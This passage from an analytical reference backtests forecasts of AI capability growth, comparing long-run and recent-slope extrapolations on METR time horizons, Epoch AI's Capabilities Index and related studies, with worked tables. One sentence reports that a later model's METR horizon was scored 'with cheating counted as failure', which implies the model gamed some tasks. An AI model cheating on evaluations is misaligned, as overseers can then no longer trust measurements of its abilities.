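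Pimpale and colleagues warned in March 2025 that o1 might mark a new way of improving models and that progress could be faster than they forecast, but they still fitted a single line, almost entirely to older kinds of model. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the frontier from data up to October 2024. Every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model, and they describe starting the forecast at that date as close to the most pessimistic choice possible for a simple extrapolation.

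Epoch AI's comparison includes a rule that needs no such judgement, the line with one automatic bend. It chooses between a constant slope and a break using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. A forecaster could have run this rule at any date without knowing what a reasoning model was, but it didn't come first on any of the three measures that sped up. Part of the split's advantage may therefore come from knowing which models belonged together, which the scores alone did not show. Some of that information was public at the time, but Epoch AI chose the split as one of its eight candidates in 2026, when it was already known that reasoning models had been important. Even with that hindsight, Epoch AI says the distinction is not perfectly clean, because developers changed several things within a few months.

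Fitting a break to the full series doesn't test whether the break improves forecasts. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compares one line with a two-piece line on METR's data and finds that the two-piece line fits better by BIC. It checks this result by repeatedly removing a random fifth of the points. METR had fitted a single line to the logarithm of the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, with an R² of 0.98. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses the same 15 models to argue for an S-curve. The same data can thus support a constant pace, a faster pace or a coming slowdown.

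### Fixed models on dated questions

Another kind of backtest keeps the models fixed while the questions change, so any trend in scores comes from drift in the tasks and not from AI progress. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open models on questions from 12 datasets of dated items, such as news stories, patents and medical abstracts. It grouped each model's scores by question date and tried to predict the model's score on the next year's or next month's questions.

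That drift can be upward or downward. In a separate test, two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news stories but worse at matching citations in more recent scientific papers. So a slope in this study is much less likely to be positive than a slope on an AI frontier.

The study mainly tests the claim that recent levels predict better than old averages. The methods it compares include the historical average, a forecast of no change, and several methods that smooth the data or project a trend. ARIMA is a family of formulas that use patterns in past values and changes, and Chronos-2 is a neural network trained on many kinds of time series. The table gives their MAEs one period ahead, where 0.01 is one percentage point. The last column comes from a separate test of 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems.

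| Method | What it projects | Annual | Monthly | LiveCodeBench (monthly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | Average of all past scores | 0.0308 | 0.0216 | 0.1549 |
| No change | Latest score | 0.0200 | 0.0174 | 0.0851 |
| Simple smoothing | Smoothed level | 0.0209 | 0.0137 | 0.0907 |
| Damped Holt | Smoothed level and fading slope | 0.0236 | 0.0139 | 0.0872 |
| Linear trend | Full slope | 0.0276 | 0.0153 | 0.0854 |
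| ARIMA | Depends on the fitted formula | 0.0227 | 0.0143 | 0.1030 |
| Chronos-2 | Patterns learned from other series | 0.0194 | 0.0134 | 0.0884 |

Using the latest score instead of the historical average cuts the error by 35% in the annual test, 20% in the monthly test and 45% on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench result held in several checks, including one limited to problems published after each model's training data ended, where the reduction was 39%.

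In the annual test, a linear trend had a 38% larger error than a no-change forecast, and damped Holt had an 18% larger error. Only Chronos-2 beat the no-change forecast, by 3%. Chronos-2 can adjust both level and slope, so this small gain isn't clear evidence that either adjustment helps.

Every smoothing and trend method beat no change in the monthly test, but the gain comes from smoothing the level, so the test only seems to reverse the earlier result. Simple smoothing, which has no slope, has a 21% smaller error than no change. Damped Holt adds a slope to the smoothed level, and its error is about 1% larger than that of simple smoothing.

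Monthly scores are noisier than yearly ones because they rest on fewer questions. For example, one dataset has 10,000 yes-or-no questions a year, or about 830 a month, on whether a legal passage cites a given case. A model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points on its yearly score and 1.7 on its monthly score. The no-change forecast repeats the latest month's score, including its noise, while smoothing averages much of the noise out. Yearly scores have less noise to remove, so smoothing them mostly makes the forecast lag behind real changes.

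On LiveCodeBench, adding a slope to simple smoothing reduced the error by 4%, but a no-change forecast did better than both and had about the same error as a linear trend. The 4% reduction is therefore not good evidence that trends improve forecasts. When scores keep moving in one direction, a smoothed level lags behind them, and adding a slope corrects part of the lag. A no-change forecast starts from the latest score, so it has no such lag to correct.

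These results are weak evidence against using slopes to forecast the AI frontier, where new models keep raising the scores. The advantage of recent levels is more likely to carry over, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds a similar advantage when the models do change. It predicts the ability of models from early 2026 by having a judge compare them with older reference models. On science tasks, the squared error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025 and 10.39 with those from 2023. The comparison method with references from early 2025 did worse than a simpler baseline with references from late 2025, so recent references mattered more than the better method.

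A historical average can also hide a change in which model is best. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, Thomas and colleagues found that the historical average picked Llama-3.1-70B as the best of the 19 models in all 11 test years, but Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on was the best in 10 of them. A lower forecast error doesn't always lead to better choices, though. In the monthly test, the no-change forecast had a smaller error than the historical average but picked the best model less often. Most of its advantage came from errors that all the models shared, such as those caused by an unusually hard month, which don't affect the ranking.

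## A worked backtest on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's backtest did not include the slope of only the last six or twelve months. Readers can run that comparison themselves, because Epoch AI publishes the ECI score and release date of every model it rates. The calculation below is this reference's own, based on Epoch AI's September 2026 table.

At half-year steps, the frontier stood at:

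| Date | Frontier | Record holder | Gain in half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2023 | 126.19 | GPT-4 | |
| 1 January 2024 | 126.19 | GPT-4 | 0.00 |
| 1 July 2024 | 130.00 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.81 |
| 1 January 2025 | 142.67 | o1 | 12.67 |
| 1 July 2025 | 147.51 | o3-pro | 4.84 |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.07 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 7.56 |
| 1 July 2026 | 162.48 | Claude Fable 5 | 7.41 |

### Half a year ahead

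The test uses four rules to forecast the frontier score six months ahead from each of four dates, from July 2024 to January 2026. The first rule predicts no change. The others add six months of growth to the latest score, based on the long-run rate since July 2023, the slope over the last twelve months, or the slope over the last six.

In January 2025, for example, the frontier had risen by 16.48 points in the three half-years since July 2023, so the long-run rate was 16.48 / 3 = 5.49 points per half-year. All of that rise came in the last twelve months, which gives a twelve-month slope of 16.48 / 2 = 8.24. The six-month slope was 12.67. These are the rates at all four origins, in points per half-year:

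| Forecast origin | Long-run rate | Twelve-month slope | Six-month slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| January 2025 | 5.49 | 8.24 | 12.67 |
| July 2025 | 5.33 | 8.76 | 4.84 |
| January 2026 | 5.78 | 6.20 | 7.56 |

Each forecast is the latest score plus one of the rates. The number in brackets is the forecast minus the true score, so it is negative when the forecast was too low.

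| Forecast origin | True score half a year later | No change | Long-run rate | Twelve-month slope | Six-month slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 142.67 | 130.00 (−12.67) | 131.91 (−10.76) | 131.91 (−10.76) | 133.81 (−8.86) |
| January 2025 | 147.51 | 142.67 (−4.84) | 148.16 (+0.65) | 150.91 (+3.40) | 155.34 (+7.83) |
| July 2025 | 155.07 | 147.51 (−7.56) | 152.84 (−2.23) | 156.27 (+1.20) | 152.35 (−2.72) |
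| January 2026 | 162.48 | 155.07 (−7.41) | 160.85 (−1.63) | 161.27 (−1.21) | 162.63 (+0.15) |
| MAE | | 8.12 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 4.89 |

All three growth rules clearly beat the no-change forecast. Among them, MAE is smallest for the long-run rate and largest for the six-month slope. The ranking by RMSE is the same: 5.57 for the long-run rate, 5.71 for the twelve-month slope, 6.07 for the six-month slope and 8.60 for no change.

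### A year ahead

The first three origins also allow forecasts a year ahead, which add each rate twice.

| Forecast origin | True score a year later | No change | Long-run rate | Twelve-month slope | Six-month slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 147.51 | 130.00 (−17.51) | 133.81 (−13.70) | 133.81 (−13.70) | 137.62 (−9.89) |
| January 2025 | 155.07 | 142.67 (−12.40) | 153.66 (−1.41) | 159.15 (+4.08) | 168.01 (+12.94) |
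| July 2025 | 162.48 | 147.51 (−14.97) | 158.17 (−4.31) | 165.02 (+2.54) | 157.19 (−5.29) |
| MAE | | 14.96 | 6.47 | 6.77 | 9.37 |

The order is the same, but the six-month slope now trails the long-run rate by 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 at half a year. The theory of short windows predicts this widening gap.

### One jump decides the ranking

Most of the pattern comes from the second half of 2024, when the frontier rose by 12.67 points. OpenAI's first reasoning models produced the whole gain, with o1-mini adding 6.64 points in September and o1 adding 6.03 in December. In July 2024, no rule predicted a rise this large. The six-month slope had the smallest error because the frontier had just begun to rise again after GPT-4's long period in the lead.

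Half a year later, the six-month slope projected another 12.67 points, but the frontier gained 4.84. The slope's year-ahead forecast was 168.01, higher than any model's score in the September 2026 table. The six-month slope had missed the jump, then extended it after it was over. The long-run rate averaged the same jump over three half-years and missed by only 0.65 points.

The six-month slope was more accurate than the long-run rate at two of the four origins, July 2024 and January 2026, and only slightly less accurate at a third. Its overall error is larger because of January 2025. Without that origin, the ranking reverses, with an MAE of 3.91 for the six-month slope, 4.39 for the twelve-month slope and 4.88 for the long-run rate. Dropping any other single origin leaves the long-run rate in first place.

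Both recent slopes also have lower errors than the long-run rate on the last two origins alone. The MAE is 1.20 for the twelve-month slope, 1.44 for the six-month slope and 1.93 for the long-run rate. By then the frontier was rising by about 7.5 points per half-year, while the long-run rate still included the flat months of 2023. Readers who care mostly about the current period could reasonably give these origins more weight, although there are only two of them.

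Averaging the long-run rate and the twelve-month slope does slightly better than any single rule. Its MAE over the four half-year forecasts is 3.68, compared with 3.82 for the long-run rate alone. With so little data, a gain of 0.14 points could easily be luck.

The four origins also provide less evidence than four independent experiments would. The jump of late 2024 is the outcome the first forecast is tested against, and it is then used to estimate at least one slope at every later origin. The year-ahead tests overlap even more, since neighbouring forecasts share half of the period they predict.

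### Moving the calendar

Nothing about 1 January and 1 July makes them the right dates for a test. The same calculation works with any start month from April to September 2023, with seven dates at half-year steps and forecasts from the third to the sixth. These are the half-year MAEs:

| First date | Long-run rate | Twelve-month slope | Six-month slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2023 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
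| 1 May 2023 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 1 June 2023 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1 July 2023 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 August 2023 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 September 2023 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Starting one month earlier, in June, reverses the ranking, even though the models and scores are the same. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. With dates in January and July, o1-mini and o1 fall into the same half-year and produce one large jump, followed by a much smaller gain. With dates in December and June, o1 falls into the next half-year together with o3, and the frontier gains 7.84 points and then 10.42. Extending the recent slope then works well because the fast half-year is followed by an even faster one.

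The July and August rows match because no model set a record in any of the Julys or Januaries between them. Across all six calendars, the average MAE is 4.34 for the long-run rate, 4.46 for the twelve-month slope and 4.66 for the six-month slope. The long-run rate's lead is small, and the calendars reuse the same releases, so they are not six independent tests. The gap between these rules and a no-change forecast is much more robust. The no-change forecast has an MAE between 8.0 and 8.5 in every calendar, well above that of any rule that projects growth.

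### Scores that changed after publication

A forecaster in January 2025 could not have had the scores used here. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so new models and benchmark results can shift an old model's score even when its own results haven't changed (Epoch AI, *FAQ*). The index has also grown from 41 benchmarks in one version (Epoch AI, *Overview*) to 59 in a later one (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*). Corrections to benchmarks also affect the index. When a benchmark has a known error rate, as the first version of FrontierMath does, Epoch AI rescales its scores so that the highest achievable result counts as 100%.

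Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that these two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The July 2024 frontier is thus exactly 130 by convention, but the others are less certain. In the September 2026 table, o1's 90% interval runs from 140.92 to 143.72 and GPT-5.2 Pro's from 153.04 to 157.24. The long-run rate beat the twelve-month slope by only 0.32 points, which is less than the width of either interval.

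Revisions have even changed which model led. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In a table Epoch AI published around early July, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.29 to 161.00. By September, Fable 5 led by 162.48 to 161.71.

#### The test on an earlier edition

An earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, with data up to December 2025, allows a partial repeat of the backtest. It scores GPT-4 at 125.80, o1 at 142.28 and o3-pro at 148.75. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score at the end of 2025, at 153.99, compared with 153.06 in the September 2026 edition. In the later edition, GPT-5.2 Pro has the highest score at the end of 2025, but the earlier edition does not include it.

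The two editions also give different frontiers for July 2024. The earlier one has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.32, which puts it ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later one has separate entries for the May version, at 127.17, and the September version, at 132.69. So the earlier entry probably combines the September model's score with the May model's date. Moving that entry to September returns the July 2024 frontier to 130.00.

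The earlier edition ends too soon to score the last origin, so the table compares half-year MAEs for the first three.

| Data | No change | Long-run rate | Twelve-month slope | Six-month slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 edition | 8.36 | 4.55 | 5.12 | 6.47 |
| Earlier edition, original dates | 7.22 | 2.72 | 3.82 | 2.72 |
| Earlier edition, Gemini 1.5 Pro moved to September | 8.00 | 3.88 | 5.36 | 5.04 |

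Correcting the date changes the ranking. With the original dates, the six-month slope ties with the long-run rate because the misdated model moves part of the late-2024 jump into the previous half-year. With the corrected date, the long-run rate is clearly first again, but the two recent slopes swap places. For forecasts a year ahead, only the first two origins are usable, and the long-run rate has the smallest error with either date. Its MAE is 5.32 with the original dates and 7.64 with the corrected one, compared with 5.80 and 11.60 for the six-month slope.

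#### A forecast with the data of the time

The earlier edition is also close to the data a forecaster would have had in January 2026. On the later data, the six-month slope's most accurate forecast was the one from that month, which missed by 0.15 points. In the earlier edition, the frontier had risen 5.24 points over the previous six months, compared with 7.56 points in the later data, because GPT-5.2 Pro was absent and o3-pro had a higher score.

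Starting from 153.99, the six-month slope therefore forecast 159.23 for July 2026, the long-run rate forecast 159.63, and the twelve-month slope forecast 159.85. Epoch AI published 161.29 around that date, so the forecasts were too low by 2.1, 1.7 and 1.4 points respectively. The six-month slope goes from most accurate to least accurate, because its earlier, nearly perfect forecast depended on scores that Epoch AI had not yet published.

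#### A longer history

Starting in July 2023 also puts the long-run rate at a disadvantage. That date falls in the middle of GPT-4's long lead, so the first half-year shows no gain, and the long-run rate in July 2024 is only 1.91 points per half-year. Starting just before GPT-4's release would have given a higher rate. The September 2026 edition leaves out models from before 2023, but the earlier edition goes back to December 2021, when Google's GLaM led with a score of 109.02.

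With the corrected Gemini date, measuring the long-run rate from January 2022 instead of July 2023 doubles its July 2024 value within the same edition, from 2.10 to 4.20 points per half-year. Its mean absolute error (MAE) over the three half-year forecasts falls from 3.88 to 3.15. With the original dates, the MAE falls from 2.72 to 2.22, which breaks the tie with the six-month slope. GLaM's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 89 to 116, but a 5-point error in it would change the July 2024 rate by only 1 point per half-year because the rise is spread over five half-years.

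## Published extrapolations compared with what happened

Knowing the outcome can influence an analyst's choice of data, window or scale in a backtest, but not in a forecast published beforehand. METR and Epoch AI each published a slower and a faster rate of progress, so anyone can check which rate better fits the models released afterwards.

### METR's two doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced METR's time horizon and estimated its growth over several periods. The time horizon doubled every 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249) across all models since 2019, every 191 days across models from 2023 onwards with the shortest tasks excluded, and every 104 days across only models from 2024.

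METR's researchers treated the 212-day doubling time as their main result. Their early data covered only 2023 and 2024, and the trend changed so much with the choice of period that they thought no extrapolation from it would be robust. They then added very short tasks so that they could measure models back to GPT-2. In a summary for general readers, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR was more open to the faster rate and mentioned reasons to think that recent trends predict better than those from before 2024.

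The choice of trend mattered most for the paper's main forecast, the date when an AI agent would have a 50% time horizon of one working month (167 hours). The long-run trend gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The trend since 2024 gave a 50% chance of a date in 2027 or early 2028. Neither forecast has resolved yet, but the same two growth rates also imply time horizons for every model released in the meantime.

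The best model in the paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, with a horizon of 59 minutes. If the horizon doubles every T days, the forecast for d days later is 59 × 2^(d/T) minutes. GPT-5 came out 164 days later, so the 212-day doubling time gives a forecast of 59 × 2^(164/212) = 101 minutes, and the 104-day doubling time gives 176 minutes.

The next table compares such forecasts with METR's later measurements on the original task set. It includes every model that set a record except Claude Opus 4.1, which held it for two days. All values are in minutes.

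| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Long-run rate (212 days) | 2024 rate (104 days) | Measured (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 70 | 83 | 94 (48 to 165) |
| Grok 4 | 135 | 92 | 145 | 109 (48 to 235) |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 101 | 176 | 138 (68 to 281) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 268 | 142 | 352 | 173 (81 to 411) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 144 | 364 | 289 (110 to 1,268) |

Errors are given in doublings because the quantity being forecast grows by doubling. A forecast of half or twice the true value is off by one doubling. The long-run rate and the 2024 rate did about equally well, with average errors of 0.49 and 0.46 doublings. A forecast of no change would have had an average error of 1.33. The long-run rate gave forecasts that were too low for all five models. The 2024 rate gave a forecast that was too low for o3 and forecasts that were too high for the other four.

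The tie depends on the last model. Up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the long-run rate was more accurate, with an average error of 0.36 doublings, compared with 0.49 for the recent rate. In January 2026, METR described growth over 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. But the doubling time measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 173 days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the endpoint and 119 days with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five days later.

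The result also depends on the starting model. Extrapolating from o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, gives an error of 0.76 doublings with the long-run rate and 0.50 with the 2024 rate. Even small revisions to the starting horizon change the errors. METR later lowered its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 59 to 56 minutes on the original tasks, and starting from the revised estimate gives errors of 0.56 doublings with the long-run rate and 0.42 with the 2024 rate.

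METR's confidence intervals are wide enough to include both forecasts for all five models. But these intervals overstate the uncertainty about growth. Kwa and colleagues explain that the errors are highly correlated between models, because a task set that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon. Such shared errors have little effect on growth rates.

An even steeper recent trend would have done much worse. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days. Starting from 59 minutes, that rate gives about 880 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 1.6 doublings too high. They had good reason to distrust this trend, because the benchmark's time estimates were too low for the easiest tasks, which made early models look worse and growth look faster.

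### The same forecasts on METR's new tasks

The result is much more one-sided on the larger task set that METR adopted in January 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 60 minutes on it, almost the same as before, but the later models score higher than they did.

| Model | Long-run rate (212 days) | 2024 rate (104 days) | Measured (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 71 | 84 | 121 (74 to 201) |
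| GPT-5 | 103 | 179 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 147 | 370 | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 186 | 602 | 719 (about 300 to 3,960) |

Here, forecasts from the long-run rate miss by an average of 1.2 doublings, and all of them fall below METR's interval. Forecasts from the 2024 rate miss by an average of 0.3 doublings, and all of them fall inside it. For Claude Opus 4.6, even a doubling time of 171 days, the fastest in Kwa and colleagues' confidence interval, gives a forecast of only 244 minutes. Their interval covered errors in measuring the past rate but not a change in the rate, so they warned that real forecasts would have larger errors.

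The forecasts were about horizons on the original tasks, so a strict comparison would use those, and it ends in a draw. The new set probably measures strong models better, because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. But human testers timed only five of those 31, and METR estimated the length of the rest. METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore have a slightly different underlying trend, which may explain some of the 2024 rate's success on the new set.

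The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is the most important in the table and the least certain. The other three values also predate METR's correction of March 2026. METR (2026) explains that the old calculation included a penalty on steep success curves. The penalty flattened every curve, which raised the 50% horizon of strong models and lowered that of weak ones.

METR then tried other reasonable choices, including leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. This changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks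 can affect the estimate.

In another test, METR counted the model as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because removing a few odd failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve fall more steeply near the hard ones.

Even allowing for these problems, the long-run forecast of 186 minutes is 1.2 doublings below 7 hours 11 minutes, while the forecast from the faster 2024 rate is 0.5 doublings above it. The faster rate gave the better forecast for this model on all of METR's readings, though by a smaller margin on some.

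Results for later models are harder to use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, the long-run rate predicts a time horizon of about 5 hours and the 2024 rate predicts about 28. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, which is almost exactly halfway between the two predictions when measured in doublings. Under the other scoring rules, the estimate was 71 hours or more, well above both predictions.

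For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the long-run rate forecasts 6 hours and the 2024 rate forecasts 40 hours. Faisal relayed a report in The Information that Astra finished tasks of about a work week in METR's November measurements. If that corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours, the 2024 rate was right to within rounding after a year and a half, and the long-run rate was 2.7 doublings too low. This evidence is second-hand and comes from another task set, so the close match is partly luck. But a moderate change in the tasks can't explain a gap of 2.7 doublings.

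### Does revising the forecast after each surprise help?

All the forecasts so far start from one date and are never revised. In practice, a forecaster revises the level, the slope or both after each new record. In a simple test on the original task set, the forecaster starts from the latest horizon at each record and predicts the horizon of the next record-setting model. The table gives the size of each error in doublings. The forecasts in the last column assume that the pace between the two latest records continues.

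| Next record | Days since the last one | No change | Long-run rate (212 days) | 2024 rate (104 days) | Latest pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 84 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 104 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

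The most accurate forecasts started from the latest level and kept the long-run growth rate. Forecasts that also changed the growth rate to match the latest gain were less accurate than predicting no growth. After o3, for example, the latest pace was one doubling every 76 days, which gives a forecast of 202 minutes for Grok 4, but the actual figure was 109. Big gains tended to precede small ones, as one would expect when developers release models at irregular intervals and each measurement has its own error.

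The test covers only five releases and horizons of up to 104 days. Over such short periods, even a badly wrong slope adds little error, so the test favours whichever rule reacts least to noise. It is evidence against adjusting forecasts to follow the latest release, but it provides little evidence about which rate to use for a forecast a year ahead, where the 2024 rate did well.

We can make one more forecast of this kind using the three doubling times METR had by its January 2026 update, all based on its new tasks: 196 days since 2019 (with the old estimates for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the three rates give 414, 471 and 565 minutes for Opus 4.6. The fastest rate was closest to the measured 719 minutes, but the slowest was closest if we use the 431 minutes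 from private tasks alone, which is also a defensible score.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, again measured in human working time. In November 2025 it published an estimated doubling time of 8 months, which it revised to 4.7 months in February 2026. In May it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two new models had exceeded the revised trend.

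The February revision therefore improved the next forecast. From the same starting level, task length grows by a factor of 1.7 in six months at the old rate and 2.4 at the new one, and the two models exceeded both projections. But May's result doesn't justify raising the growth rate again, because two models are too few to distinguish a lasting increase in pace from a one-off jump.

### Epoch AI's slopes before and after April 2024

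Epoch AI published a similar pair of rates for its capabilities index. It fitted a line with one bend to the 17 record-setting models in its data from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and kept the one with the best fit, 8 April 2024. The line rises 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

The evidence for a bend was decent at the time but not overwhelming. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better than a single straight line about 80% of the time on BIC, a measure that penalizes extra parameters. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. Epoch AI also cautions in its newsletter that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

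Comparing the newer slope with the older slope of 8.3 is a weak test, because a forecaster who ignored the bend would have averaged over the whole history instead. The frontier rose from 109.02 in January 2022 to 153.99 in January 2026, or 11.2 points a year. The recent slope has to forecast better than this long-run rate.

The next table shows forecasts of the frontier on two later dates, starting from 153.99 on 1 January 2026. The second date is the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra.

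| Rule | 1 July 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 154.0 | 154.0 |
| Slope before April 2024 (8.3 a year) | 158.1 | 159.6 |
| Long-run rate (11.2 a year) | 159.6 | 161.5 |
| Slope since April 2024 (15.5 a year) | 161.7 | 164.4 |
| Score that Epoch AI published | 161.3 | 167 |

The slope since April 2024 gave the most accurate forecast for both dates. It missed by 0.4 points in July and 2.6 in September, compared with 1.7 and 5.5 for the long-run rate. It used a fairly long recent window of 21 months, starting at a plausible break. In the worked backtest on the same edition, the slopes of the last six and twelve months did worse, missing the July score by 2.1 and 1.4 points.

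The September 2026 edition has a starting value of 155.07. Extrapolating from there to Astra's release date gives 162.6 with the long-run rate and 165.4 with the newer slope. Both forecasts are closer to 167, and the newer slope's is still the closer of the two by almost 3 points.

Epoch AI's newest trend line did slightly better, though over a much shorter forecast horizon. It was fitted to record-setting reasoning models using data as of 1 September 2026, two days before Astra came out. The line rises by 14 points a year and gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, which is within that interval.

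A forecast that started from the latest record would have done worse here. Claude Fable 5 had held the record at 162.5 since 9 June, and two days of growth would have added almost nothing. The fitted line kept rising while no developer released a better model, so it anticipated most of Astra's gain. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value worked better than starting from the line for technology costs. An AI frontier differs from a cost series because its latest value can be months old. If the last record is old, a forecaster should either count growth from its release date or start from a line through several records.

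Epoch AI's newer slope and METR's 2024 rate both proved right, but largely on the same models, so their successes are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

#### A long-run trend that was far too slow

A trend fitted to models from 2019 to April 2026 gave a median forecast that time horizons on tasks a model must solve without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* later tested Astra on the same tasks and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based only on mathematics tasks, was 30 minutes.

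A model from September 2026 had passed the forecast for 2028 and may have reached the one for the end of the decade. Even the bottom of Astra's full range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast. The long-run trend was clearly wrong over a period of months. A recent slope might not have predicted the gain either, because much of it may have come from a single model.

### The case for an S-curve

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. Their February 2026 paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau fits the data about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and placed the curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes begins to slow, at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

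An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point. The record was 94 minutes (o3) before that date and 109 minutes (Grok 4) after it, so the curve's ceiling must be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level, at 289 minutes on METR's original task set. METR added it to its public chart on 19 December 2025, but the paper's data ended one model earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 was further above the ceiling, at about 12 hours on the new tasks.

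On the data it was fitted to, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimizing squared error in minutes, the same measure used in this comparison, while METR fitted its line to logarithms. The oldest models hardly affect squared error in minutes. Predicting 0 instead of 5 minutes for GPT-4 adds only 25 to the sum, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 12% adds about 400. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast of 0 for GPT-4 would be an infinite error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that all their results are in-sample.

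They also propose a model in which an AI system's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove a general result about such products, which is easiest to see from growth rates. Early on, each component adds a constant amount to the exponential growth rate, and after its inflection point it adds almost nothing. With three components, total growth starts at roughly three times the rate of a single one, then falls to twice, then once, and finally stops as each component levels off. Progress that looks exponential can therefore come entirely from technologies that each level off, but it lasts only as long as developers keep finding new ones.

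In this version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Results since then show no flattening. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 4.5 points between June and September, slightly more than it would have at 15.5 points a year. METR's November results reportedly put the doubling time at around 3.6 months. A few months are too short a period to reject a plateau that was due to begin in mid-2026, but the forecast was already too low in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 was far above both curves.

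Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile existing forecasts are. They write that they don't aim to provide a rigorous forecast of their own and that continued exponential growth is plausible, so it would be unfair to judge the paper only as a failed forecast. In the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, titled *Position*, they also call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. Checking the curve against models outside the sample is one test of this kind.

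METR prefers an exponential for two reasons. It fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also sees no sign of a slowdown, and without one, an S-curve's ceiling is almost impossible to estimate. For example, one S-curve fit put the ceiling near 200 minutes, and the next model exceeded it.

That second argument also limits METR's forecasts. If the data can't locate a ceiling, they can't rule out one just beyond the latest model. They also can't rule out growth faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues expect such growth in the long run if anyone builds an AI that can do every task a human expert can, because its time horizon would be infinite and steady doubling never reaches infinity.

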